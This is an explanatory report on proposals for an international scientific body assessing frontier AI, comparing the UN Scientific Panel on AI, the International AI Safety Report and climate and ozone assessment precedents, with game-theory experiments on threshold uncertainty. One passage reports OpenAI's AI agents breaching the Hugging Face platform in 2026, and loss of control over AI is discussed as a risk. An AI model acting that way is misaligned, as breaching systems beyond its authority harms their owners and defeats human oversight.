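# An intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI: purpose, scientific advice and feasibility

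## The proposal and the bodies it was modelled on

The Commission on Frontier AI is a proposed standing international body that would convene experts to assess what the most capable general-purpose AI systems (frontier AI) can do, what benefits and risks they bring, and how governments might manage both. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as one of four institutions that the world might need, and modelled it on the bodies that assess research on climate change, biodiversity and the ozone layer for governments. Nobody has founded an organisation of that name, but two existing efforts do much of what it would do. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 experts, who report to governments every year. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua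 Bengio, reviews research on general-purpose AI. Bengio also co-wrote the 2023 paper, and he now co-chairs the UN Panel, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that he founded.

The proposal has become more important since 2023 because governments are now discussing measures that require some agreement on the facts. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also said countries needed a shared understanding of emerging risks. Two months earlier, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier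 AI control call* (2026). Any such arrangement needs a list of dangers to cover and some view of how serious each one is. States could negotiate that list among themselves, but the proposed Commission on Frontier AI is designed so that they ask scientists first.

### The 2023 paper

The paper has eleven authors. Most held university posts in Britain, Canada or the United States. Three worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI and another as a contractor to OpenAI, and the Commission would assess both companies' products.

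Ho and colleagues argued for international action largely because harm from AI can cross borders. People can use a model far from where it was built, and an accident or attack in one country can harm others, so a state that regulates well at home may still fail to protect its own population. Rival governments that expect strategic gains from AI also have a reason to regulate their own developers lightly. Ho and colleagues were also concerned that poorer countries could miss out on AI's benefits, because frontier companies may not build for those countries' needs and many people there lack the computing power or training to use what the companies do build. They used these problems to derive eight functions that international bodies might perform, and divided the functions among four institutions.

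| Function | What it involves | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | Studying how systems fail or enable misuse, and developing remedies | AI Safety Project |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Spreading a common understanding of what advanced AI brings and how to reduce its risks | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Develop frontier AI | Building cutting-edge systems | Frontier AI Collaborative |
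| Distribute and enable access to AI | Providing systems, along with education and infrastructure | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Set safety norms and standards | Writing guidelines for development, deployment and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Support implementation of standards | Helping states and developers to apply the guidelines | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Monitor compliance | Auditing, evaluating, certifying and licensing | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
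| Control inputs | Managing or monitoring models, computing power and data | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would acquire or build advanced systems and offer them to societies that the market serves badly. The AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need to work on technical safeguards.

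Trager, who co-wrote the paper, has recently argued for the standards organisation in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. He argues that states could build such a body within months, because it would judge whether governments regulate their companies properly and would not send inspectors to the companies themselves. One standard he suggests is a ban on deploying models that pose serious biological risks. A standards body could judge more easily which models those are if a scientific assessment already existed.

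The Commission would produce assessments, and would not set rules or build systems. Ho and colleagues suggested topics such as which measures would help countries use AI for sustainable development, how regulation affects innovation, who benefits from AI, and which capabilities have both beneficial and harmful uses. They expected the Commission to inform the public and give policymakers a source of expertise, and thought this work would help spread useful technology and make AI development safer. They left harmonising national regulations and easing geopolitical rivalry to other institutions.

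Agreement among experts matters because states that hear contradictory advice have trouble acting together. Experts disagreed widely in 2023, even on whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and the authors feared that the disagreement would deepen as the effects of AI multiplied. Some dangers also call for action before they materialise, and governments can hardly prepare if nobody has worked out how AI might develop. The authors thought an internationally representative group of experts could begin that work.

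The paper named two difficulties. One was that an assessment body reviews existing research, and in 2023 there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. The paper contrasted this with a recent climate assessment, which 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote on the basis of 14,000 papers. AI's development was also hard to predict. Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a summary for Google DeepMind, wrote of "extreme uncertainty about AI trajectories and capabilities". As a remedy, the paper proposed that the Commission recruit highly competent experts from the cutting edge of the field and stimulate the missing research through conferences, workshops and research agendas. The Commission might also begin with a "conceptual framework", a document of common terms and ideas that lets researchers connect separate strands of work.

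A Commission that did all this would be helping to create the field it was supposed to assess, and the climate precedent suggests that this is slow. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, quotes Roberts, a critic of the analogy, who points out that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the founding of the climate panel.

The other difficulty was politicization. Governments have economic and strategic stakes in an assessment's conclusions, so Ho and colleagues wanted a clear buffer between the experts and the officials. They favoured broad geographic representation in the main decision-making bodies and working groups made up mostly of scientists. They also suggested the climate panel's rule that assessments be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning that they inform a choice without recommending one.

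Politicization is harder to resist when the science is less established. When governments nominate climate scientists, they draw on a robust discipline whose settled results limit how far politics can distort a report. According to the proposal, advanced AI had no comparable discipline, so broad representation might reduce the Commission's ability to reach a meaningful consensus.

They judged the Commission's objective "worthwhile in most circumstances", but they thought that a Commission, especially one with broad political representation, might not build scientific consensus. The pace of AI might call for more nimble bodies, such as scientific advisory panels with less formal structure and less political authority. They were reasoning from analogy, since nobody had yet tried either design on frontier AI.

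### Governments as members and governments as clients

A body is intergovernmental when its members are states. Government representatives sit in its highest organ, usually a plenary, and decide its programme, budget and rules. Experts work for the body but are not members. Governments can also create a panel of independent experts, and even appoint everyone on it, without being members themselves. These experts speak in their own name, and their report can be published without any government's agreement.

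The UN Panel consists of 40 independent experts. The UN General Assembly appoints them to serve "in their personal capacity" under its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025). They present their annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and other interested parties, but the resolution does not provide for governments to approve the report. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have a limited way to guide the Panel's administration and governance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

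Ho and colleagues called their Commission intergovernmental but wanted a buffer between experts and officials. The three bodies they modelled it on balance government involvement and expert independence differently.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), established in 1988, is strictly a panel of governments. Their representatives meet in plenary at least once a year and settle the budget, the work programme and the scope and outline of reports by consensus, according to the IPCC. Governments also decide whether to produce a given report and by when, as De Pryck explains in *Governmental approval*. More than a thousand scientists, all volunteers, then write the reports, according to the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies that reviewed the IPCC's procedures. Governments nominate candidates, but the leadership of each working group selects the scientists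 and may add experts it knows from their publications. The IPCC's *Principles and Procedures* call for a mix of disciplines, regions and sexes, and of newcomers and veterans. Finally, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, together with the scientists who wrote the report. A full cycle takes six to seven years.

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which began work in 2012, follows much the same plan. A plenary of its member states sets the rules of procedure. Governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Oweke puts the IPBES assessment cycle at three years, about half as long as the IPCC's. Ho and colleagues also used IPBES as the example for the conceptual framework they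 recommended. Biodiversity research, like AI research, comes from disciplines that do not share a vocabulary.

The Scientific Assessment Panel serves the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years, and to convene expert panels and set their terms of reference beforehand. Scientists write and review the assessment, agree on its summary among themselves, and report to the parties, who do not negotiate the wording. Governments therefore receive the assessment but do not help write it, as with the UN Panel, and in this respect the ozone panel is a closer precedent for the UN Panel than the IPCC is. However, the Montreal Protocol obliges its parties to revisit their rules in light of what the scientists report, and the governments that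 receive the UN Panel's findings have no such treaty on AI.

### From the first calls to the UN Panel's first report

The idea of an "IPCC for AI" predates the 2023 paper. In 2018 France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. *International AI Institutions* describes how the plan became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser forum for governments and experts. Kemp and others, who were among the researchers backing the original plan, wanted a full assessment every three years, with quick assessments of special issues in between.

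Interest revived in the spring of 2023, when three founders of OpenAI called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, to govern superintelligence. Guterres supported the idea, and others soon proposed bodies modelled on the IPCC or the UN's civil aviation agency (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Ho and colleagues published their paper that July. In October Guterres set up an advisory body of about 40 experts. In November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which led to the Safety Report. By March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment thought the search for a single institution had faded because the problems and the actors were too varied for one body.

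The proposal for a scientific panel survived this change of mood. On 19 September 2024 the UN advisory body made such a panel the first of its recommendations, again modelled on the IPCC, but declined to propose a full governing body like the IAEA. *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*, an AFP report in The Star, gives the advisory body's reasoning, which resembles that of the 2023 paper. The body argued that AI moves so fast that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge, and that continued assessment would keep the world from being surprised. It was also concerned that many countries were missing from existing efforts. Only seven of the UN's 193 member states took part in all seven of the major AI initiatives it examined, and 118 took part in none.

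Three days later, on 22 September 2024, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which member states decided to establish the Panel and the Global Dialogue. After eleven more months of negotiation, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution limits the Panel to non-military AI.

The consensus broke in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

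The members first met online on 3 March and had about four months to agree on working methods and prepare findings for the first Global Dialogue. Guterres told them they were in a race against time (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). On 1 July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a seven-part preliminary report covering subjects from the science of AI to its effects on economies, security and human rights. Governments heard the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

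A short paper followed on 21 September, about the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's AI agents that summer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the members' conclusions. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May. Under resolution 79/325, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, at the session that opens in September 2027.

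## How a shared assessment could change what governments do

An expert panel can publish a report, as the UN Panel did in July 2026, without any government changing its policy. Ho and colleagues expected expert consensus to make states share a desire for measures against AI risks, but they said little about how it would do so. For a report to change policy, four conditions have to hold. Governments must lack knowledge that the experts can supply, trust the source, and be able to use the findings in decisions they face. A government that believes the findings must also have a reason to act differently. Political scientists have studied the first three conditions mostly through environmental policy. Economists have studied the fourth with game theory and laboratory experiments, and their results are less encouraging for a body such as the Commission.

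### Knowledge that governments need and trust

The political scientist Peter Haas argued in his *Introduction* (1992) to a collection of case studies that officials who do not understand a technical problem may not know what their own country's interests are. They need an account of how a physical or social process works and what would follow from each action, which is more useful to them than raw data or guesses about what other states intend. Haas thought they could get it from an "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Members of the network may tell officials where the national interest lies, or they may point out which aspects of a problem matter and let officials work out the national interest themselves. Officials who accept the advice may then influence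 other governments. The network's influence lasts longer if its members gain power inside ministries and international secretariats.

AI does not fit this account well, because experts disagreed so widely in 2023 that governments had no single network of this kind to consult. The Commission would have to help such a network form before it could have the influence Haas described. It would also give up one means of influence, because Haas's experts propose specific policies, while the Commission's members would only set out the options.

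Governments may not use expert advice even when the experts agree. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) found that efforts to apply science to policy are more likely to succeed if the information is credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. According to the paper *Volcano alert level systems*, this finding rests on more than 30 case studies. Information is credible if its users think it meets scientific standards. It is relevant (the original term is "salient") if it arrives in time to inform a choice they have to make. It is legitimate if they think the process that produced it was fair and took account of their concerns.

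*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, an earlier working paper (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), uses a simple example to explain why all three qualities matter. A scientist advising one official has to learn which questions the official faces, or the advice will be useless. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the official must decide whom to believe. If several officials with different concerns need the advice, each will also ask who chose the questions and whose concerns counted.

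An assessment can fail because it is weak in just one of these respects. The parties to the UN's biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it examined questions that hardly interested them. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries began to object that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

Measures that strengthen one quality of an assessment can weaken another. Officials who help choose the questions make an assessment more relevant, but critics may then suspect that politics influenced the answers. Scientists can avoid that suspicion by working in isolation, though they may then answer questions that are of no use to governments. The UN Panel faces a similar trade-off with its thematic briefs, short single-issue papers that it can publish between annual reports. The briefs can reach governments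 sooner, but they undergo less scientific scrutiny, as Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations article.

Credibility is a particular problem for a new body because it has no track record. Officials often cannot check a technical finding themselves, so they consider who took part, how the experts worked and whether the organisation has been right before. Cash and colleagues also warn that opponents of an assessment's implications will point to any uncertainty or disagreement in it, and an honest report on frontier AI would contain a lot of both. The cases in their working paper came from water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, where governments were not competing to build what the experts were assessing.

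### The threshold game

Even if governments trust an assessment and can use it, each may prefer to let others bear the cost of preventing a disaster. Economists study this problem with a threshold game.

In a simple game, five players can each pay towards preventing a disaster. If their payments total at least a threshold T, the disaster does not happen. Otherwise, every player suffers a loss L. In climate policy, a payment stands for cutting emissions. In AI policy, it could stand for delaying a model's release or funding safety tests.

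Let L be 20, and suppose everyone knows that T is 25, so that an equal share is 5. If the other four players pay their shares, the fifth will pay 5 to avoid losing 20. Sharing the cost is therefore a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody can gain by changing course alone. Nobody paying is also an equilibrium, because a single player would have to spend 25 to save 20. In this situation, called a coordination game, all five prefer the first outcome and only need to assure one another that they will pay. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a treaty can work under such conditions because the threat of catastrophe is enough to enforce it.

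Now suppose the players know only that T lies somewhere between a and b, with every value equally likely. Once the total has reached a, each further unit lowers the probability of disaster by 1/(b − a). A player who pays for that unit spends 1 and reduces his or her own expected loss by L/(b − a). A self-interested player will therefore pay only if

L/(b − a) > 1

or, in other words, if the loss is greater than the width of the range.

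If T lies between 0 and 50, each unit a player spends saves that player only 20/50, or 0.4, so nobody pays. Yet each unit saves the five players 2 in total, so all of them would be better off if everyone paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which self-interest leads to an outcome that everybody dislikes. If T lies between 20 and 30, a further unit saves the player who spends it 20/10, or 2, and is worth paying for, but only once the others have brought the total to 20, since no smaller total can prevent the disaster. The players still need to trust one another, though none of them can gain by cheating the rest. T averages 25 in all three versions, which differ only in how precisely the players know it.

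A small scientific advance may therefore make no difference. If experts narrowed the range from 0–50 to 10–40, the value of a unit would rise from 0.4 to about 0.67, but self-interested players would still contribute nothing. Uncertainty about the size of the loss does less damage, because risk-neutral players respond to the average loss. Doubt about whether the disaster can happen at all is more serious. If the players think there is a one-in-ten chance that the danger is real, their expected loss falls from 20 to 2, and they will not contribute even when the range is 20–30. Experts on AI could therefore disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be and still give governments a reason to cooperate, but they would need to agree that it was likely enough to matter and roughly where the danger began.

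### Laboratory tests

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05, but each member lost €15 if the group bought too few. The students did not know that the game represented climate policy. They first made non-binding proposals for their group's target and non-binding pledges about their own purchases, and then decided how many chips to buy.

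When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided disaster. All ten did when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, 16 of the 20 groups bought so few that disaster was certain, and the other four still faced at least an 80% chance of it. Where only the threshold was uncertain, the average proposal was 166 chips and the average group bought 77. When the threshold and the loss were known, 98% of students contributed at least what they had pledged, compared with 18% when the threshold was uncertain.

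Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how narrow the range has to be. An expensive chip cost its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it earned, so avoiding a €15 loss justified buying one only if the range was narrower than about 15.8 chips (15/0.95). The researchers compared five versions of the game, with ten groups of ten students in each.

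| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30% chance of escaping disaster. No group escaped in the 140–160 version, although the range was only ten chips wider. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results, so the new evidence is in the three middle rows, and it fits the theory closely.

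Unlike these students, governments would learn about a danger gradually and could respond more than once. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Each group had to raise a threshold sum, and its members lost 90% of their remaining money if it fell short. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that the range had narrowed to either $84–156 or $108–132.

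The less precise warning had little effect, but the more precise one raised total contributions to about the level of the groups that had known the threshold from the start. Judged against a threshold of $120, 30% of groups succeeded without a warning, 40% after the less precise warning, 70% after the more precise one and 90% when they knew the threshold. With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant, but the more precise warning significantly increased contributions in the second half of the game.

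Later research might also reveal that a danger is closer than experts thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested this with 750 people in groups of five. Some groups started with a threshold range of 50–150 tokens and learned halfway through that the threshold was actually close to 150. They contributed more afterwards, but only 28% reached 150 tokens after a moderately precise warning and 36% after a very precise one. Among groups that started with a range of 100–200, 28% reached 150 tokens.

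Groups that knew the threshold did not always reach it. All of them did when it was 100 tokens, but only 64% did when it was 150, which required three-quarters of the players' money. The cost of prevention therefore matters as well as the precision of the science. Contrary to most earlier results, a threshold range of 50–150 tokens did not significantly reduce contributions compared with a known threshold of 100.

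Students and online volunteers playing for small sums are an imperfect model of governments. The players in these experiments were also interchangeable, whereas a few countries produce a large share of the world's emissions. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that a large emitter has reason to cut emissions if it is confident that enough others will do the same. Frontier AI is concentrated in even fewer countries, so a Commission's findings would have to persuade those governments in particular.

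### Where the danger begins in AI

If the theory is right, a Commission could help states cooperate by narrowing the uncertainty about where serious danger begins. If it truthfully reported that the threshold might lie almost anywhere, states might behave much as before. Such a report could still do some good, because the students who faced the widest range bought far more chips than pure self-interest would predict, and Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people contribute more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold.

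Nobody has identified a comparable threshold for AI. The nearest equivalents are proposed limits on the computing power used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for treaties that would regulate models above such a limit. The suggested limits ranged ten-thousandfold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations. Several proposals would also revise the limit regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. These figures reflect caution and ease of monitoring as well as estimates of danger, so they are only a rough sign of how far experts disagree. Still, the gap would leave negotiators with little idea of how much restraint was enough.

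A Commission might make more progress by addressing one specific danger at a time. Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti's suggestion to identify what evidence would persuade policymakers to intervene, then design tests to produce it. His example is a randomised trial of whether AI enables people without expertise to make biological weapons. Governments would learn more about where that danger begins from a clear result than from another general survey of risks.

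If the theory is right that a narrow range leads to cooperation and a wide one does not, experts who want governments to act have a motive to sound more certain than they are. That could work once, but a body that gave a falsely narrow range would lose credibility when events proved it wrong.

### What happened with ozone and climate

Governments have had decades to act on assessments of the ozone layer and the climate, with very different results. When evidence emerged that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying ozone, a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers collected the research and took it to governments and CFC manufacturers. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) credits the network with helping both groups form their policies and with influencing the timing and strictness of the rules. Haas and his fellow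 contributors tried to isolate the influence of experts by comparing officials' behaviour over time and comparing countries with and without active expert networks. However, Haas was testing a theory he had helped to develop.

The science was far from complete when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) describes major changes in scientific understanding after the treaty, and revisits a 1985 claim that Antarctica was suffering extreme seasonal losses of ozone. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, with stronger evidence, the parties agreed to phase the chemicals out completely by 2000. Boileau, writing as a UN Environment Programme official in *Engaging the Global Environment Outlook to Advance Evidence-Informed Decision Making* (2022), says that early scientific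 assessments supported the treaty's bans and phase-out targets. The scientific panel and a panel on technology and economics helped the parties make later decisions.

This sequence suggests that governments can begin to cooperate without complete consensus. They can sign a modest agreement and tighten it as the evidence improves, provided that the agreement obliges them to reassess the evidence. But countries also had reasons to take part besides the assessments. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the treaty's success to its restrictions on trade with countries that stayed outside. If a country would lose more from those restrictions than it would gain by leaving the effort to others, it will want to join as long as it expects others to join too. The treaty turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game without anyone having to locate a threshold. A Commission on Frontier AI could supply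 assessments like those on ozone, but it would have no power to restrict trade.

The IPCC's effect on policy is harder to establish. Researchers generally credit its reports with contributing to the Paris Agreement of 2015, but they have seldom tested such claims. They still disagree about whether, and under what conditions, assessments affect how societies deal with environmental problems, a question Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) examined in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*. Some of the influence may come from writing a report, which brings together people who would not otherwise meet. In *Global environmental assessments*, Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch (2017) studied the IPCC's 2014 report on limiting climate change and a UN environmental assessment, and described how such work creates or alters personal contacts through which ideas can spread. Their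 account relies on the perceptions of participants, who may overestimate their own effect, and it does not show whether emissions fell as a result.

The climate negotiations fit the threshold experiments fairly well. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments endorsed "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators wanted a limit from science because nobody would have believed one that politicians had chosen. Yet the cuts countries pledged were almost certain to miss the target. The limit was also less scientific than the Accord implied. Hurlstone and colleagues note that scientists agree dangerous thresholds exist but have not established that one lies at 2°C, and within a year negotiators were discussing 1.5°C instead. The IPCC seems to have helped governments agree on a common goal without giving each enough reason to do its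 part. Other explanations are possible, since replacing fossil fuels is a much larger task than replacing CFCs.

### When governments disagree about interests

One could object that governments are divided over AI because their interests differ, and that no scientific report will change this. The laboratory results lend this some support. Students who faced a threshold between 100 and 200 chips all knew the same odds and the same loss, so they had no facts to disagree about, but they still failed to cooperate.

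Haas also concluded that the distribution of power among states strongly affects how far governments follow expert advice. In the collection he introduced, Ikenberry studied the economic settlement between Britain and the United States after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only on matters that were not politically contested.

However, interests depend partly on facts. The students who faced a range of 145–155 chips had the same money and the same potential loss as those who faced 140–160, but slightly more precise information made cooperation worthwhile for them. A government that sees no advantage in restraining its AI companies might likewise change its mind if it learned that a particular capability threatened its own population.

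Shared facts also narrow what governments can bargain over. Suppose two governments are negotiating Trager's suggested ban on deploying models that pose serious biological risks. If they have not agreed which models pose these risks, each can present its commercial interests as scientific doubt, or offer to give up models that were never dangerous. If both accept an expert assessment of which models are dangerous, they still have to settle who inspects, who pays and what happens to violators. But neither can easily reopen the question of which models are dangerous without disputing experts it has already accepted. The threshold experiments did not test this argument, because every player in a group received the same information.

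Better information could also divide governments. In the threshold game everybody suffers the same loss, but an assessment might find that a danger from AI would mainly harm countries with weak cyber defences. Better-protected countries would then have less reason to help pay for prevention.

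## What the body would be asked, and how existing bodies compare

Experts can reduce governments' doubts about a danger only if their mandate allows them to examine it. A mandate is the founding text that sets out which questions they may take up and what kind of report they must write. Ho and colleagues left much of the Commission's mandate open. The people who set up the UN Panel and the Safety Report had to settle these matters and made different choices.

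### How much of AI to cover

The 2026 edition of the Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on "emerging risks", by which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mean those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. These include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and effects on jobs and human autonomy. The previous edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics, partly so that their report would complement the UN Panel's.

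The UN Panel has a much wider remit. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 requires it to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and does not limit it to frontier systems. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) divided the subject into seven domains: AI science and its likely course; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and governance. The report is mostly about general-purpose systems but also discusses AI built for single tasks.

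A broad report is useful even to governments without frontier developers. The UN Panel's members give the example of Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, where machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry there can act on this finding immediately but can do little about loss of control over a model in California.

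Countries that do not build frontier AI still have to live with its dangers. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, made this point at a February 2026 session on the Safety Report, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Singapore builds no airliners, she said, but it has to care how others build and maintain them because millions of people pass through its airport.

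A broad scope also limits depth. The UN Panel's report covers security, systems and the environment in three pages, while the Safety Report has seven pages on cyberattacks alone and eight on loss of control. The UN Panel's later reports may be longer, since it had little time to prepare the first. Even so, experts who must cover seven domains every year will find it hard to examine any one of them as deeply.

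If a mandate covers only frontier systems, someone has to keep deciding which systems qualify. Ho and colleagues noted that models at the frontier one year were outdated and widely available the next. A strict rule would therefore make experts stop studying a dangerous capability just as more people gained access to it. The Safety Report reduces this problem by organising its work around types of risk, and it includes a section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

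The body would find it hard to leave out benefits, because a government that wants to restrict what AI models can do in biology needs to know how much medical research it would lose as well as how much danger it would avoid. But the benefits are easier to measure than the risks. The UN Panel could report that AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which over three million researchers now use, while nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened. Readers of a balanced report may give the benefits more weight simply because researchers have documented them better.

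### Reviewing research or producing it

The UN Panel and the Safety Report review existing research and do not run experiments. Readers can check a review against the original studies, and the reviewers do not have to grade their own results. But they can assess only published research, which can leave large gaps. For example, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) notes that researchers submitted more than 25,000 papers to the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, yet there was still very little evidence of what people use large AI models for. The companies that run the models hold most of that information.

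A body with its own research staff could test models and might persuade companies to share such data. It would need a lot of computing power and the developers' cooperation. Ho and colleagues assigned this kind of work to their proposed AI Safety Project, but thought even a body dedicated to research might struggle to get enough access to models.

An assessment body can also use research that others do with policymakers in mind. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 Safety Report drew on new scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Commission's research agendas and workshops would serve a similar purpose.

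### Leaving out military AI

The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes the negotiations on resolution 79/325, led by Costa Rica and Spain, as arduous. The military exclusion widened as the talks progressed. In a UN General Assembly draft of June 2025, "non-military" described only the scope of the earlier Global Digital Compact. In the next draft, it described the focus of the resolution itself. By the draft of 17 July, the limit covered all activities of the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, and the final text kept that wording.

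The exclusion may have helped the resolution pass without a vote, since no government had to fear that a UN body would examine its weapons programmes. But it also considerably limits what the UN Panel can advise on. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* that Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, whose experts report every five years and can write about military uses, concluded in 2026 that military AI had become "a transformative force in active conflicts". A government might also resist limits on frontier AI because it expects a military advantage, and the UN Panel cannot assess whether that advantage is real.

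The military exclusion also affects the study of dangers to civilians. The UN Panel's members decided that their mandate excludes the misuse of chemical and biological technologies insofar as it concerns the military domain. They can still study misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups, and they list it among the subjects where the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions. But a model that helps an amateur grow a pathogen might also help a state's weapons scientists, and experts would learn about both from many of the same tests.

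Hacking raises a similar difficulty. Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated groups are among those using AI in cyber operations. The resolution does not define military purposes, so the UN Panel's members will have to decide how much of this activity they may examine.

### Findings without recommendations

Both bodies inform policy without prescribing it. A government can more easily accept a finding that does not commit it to a particular law, and scientists have no special authority to decide how much economic growth a given reduction in risk is worth. But an official who reads that AI may help novices build biological weapons still does not know the possible responses or their trade-offs.

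At the February session, Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official and a senior adviser to the Safety Report, said that something was missing between the scientific findings and legislation. Bengio suggested that scientists could set out several policies and their likely consequences without choosing among them. This would help, but the choice of options could itself become political. If the experts listed voluntary and mandatory testing but left out a ban, supporters of a ban would reasonably feel that the experts had taken sides. Governments could guard against this by asking the experts to include particular options.

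The UN Panel has already come close to recommending a policy. Its members write that existing venues for talks among developers, states and scientists are "partial and ad hoc", that the world needs more sustained processes, and that a UN-based platform is "one promising option". These statements may well be right, but critics of the UN could read them as a UN panel arguing for a larger UN role.

### Who controls the Safety Report

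The British government commissioned the Safety Report after the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an interim edition appeared in May 2024 and a full one in January 2025. A second full edition followed in February 2026. The writers also issue shorter "key updates" between editions, the first in October 2025 on new capabilities and what they imply for risk. Britain's AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, which Mila helps to staff.

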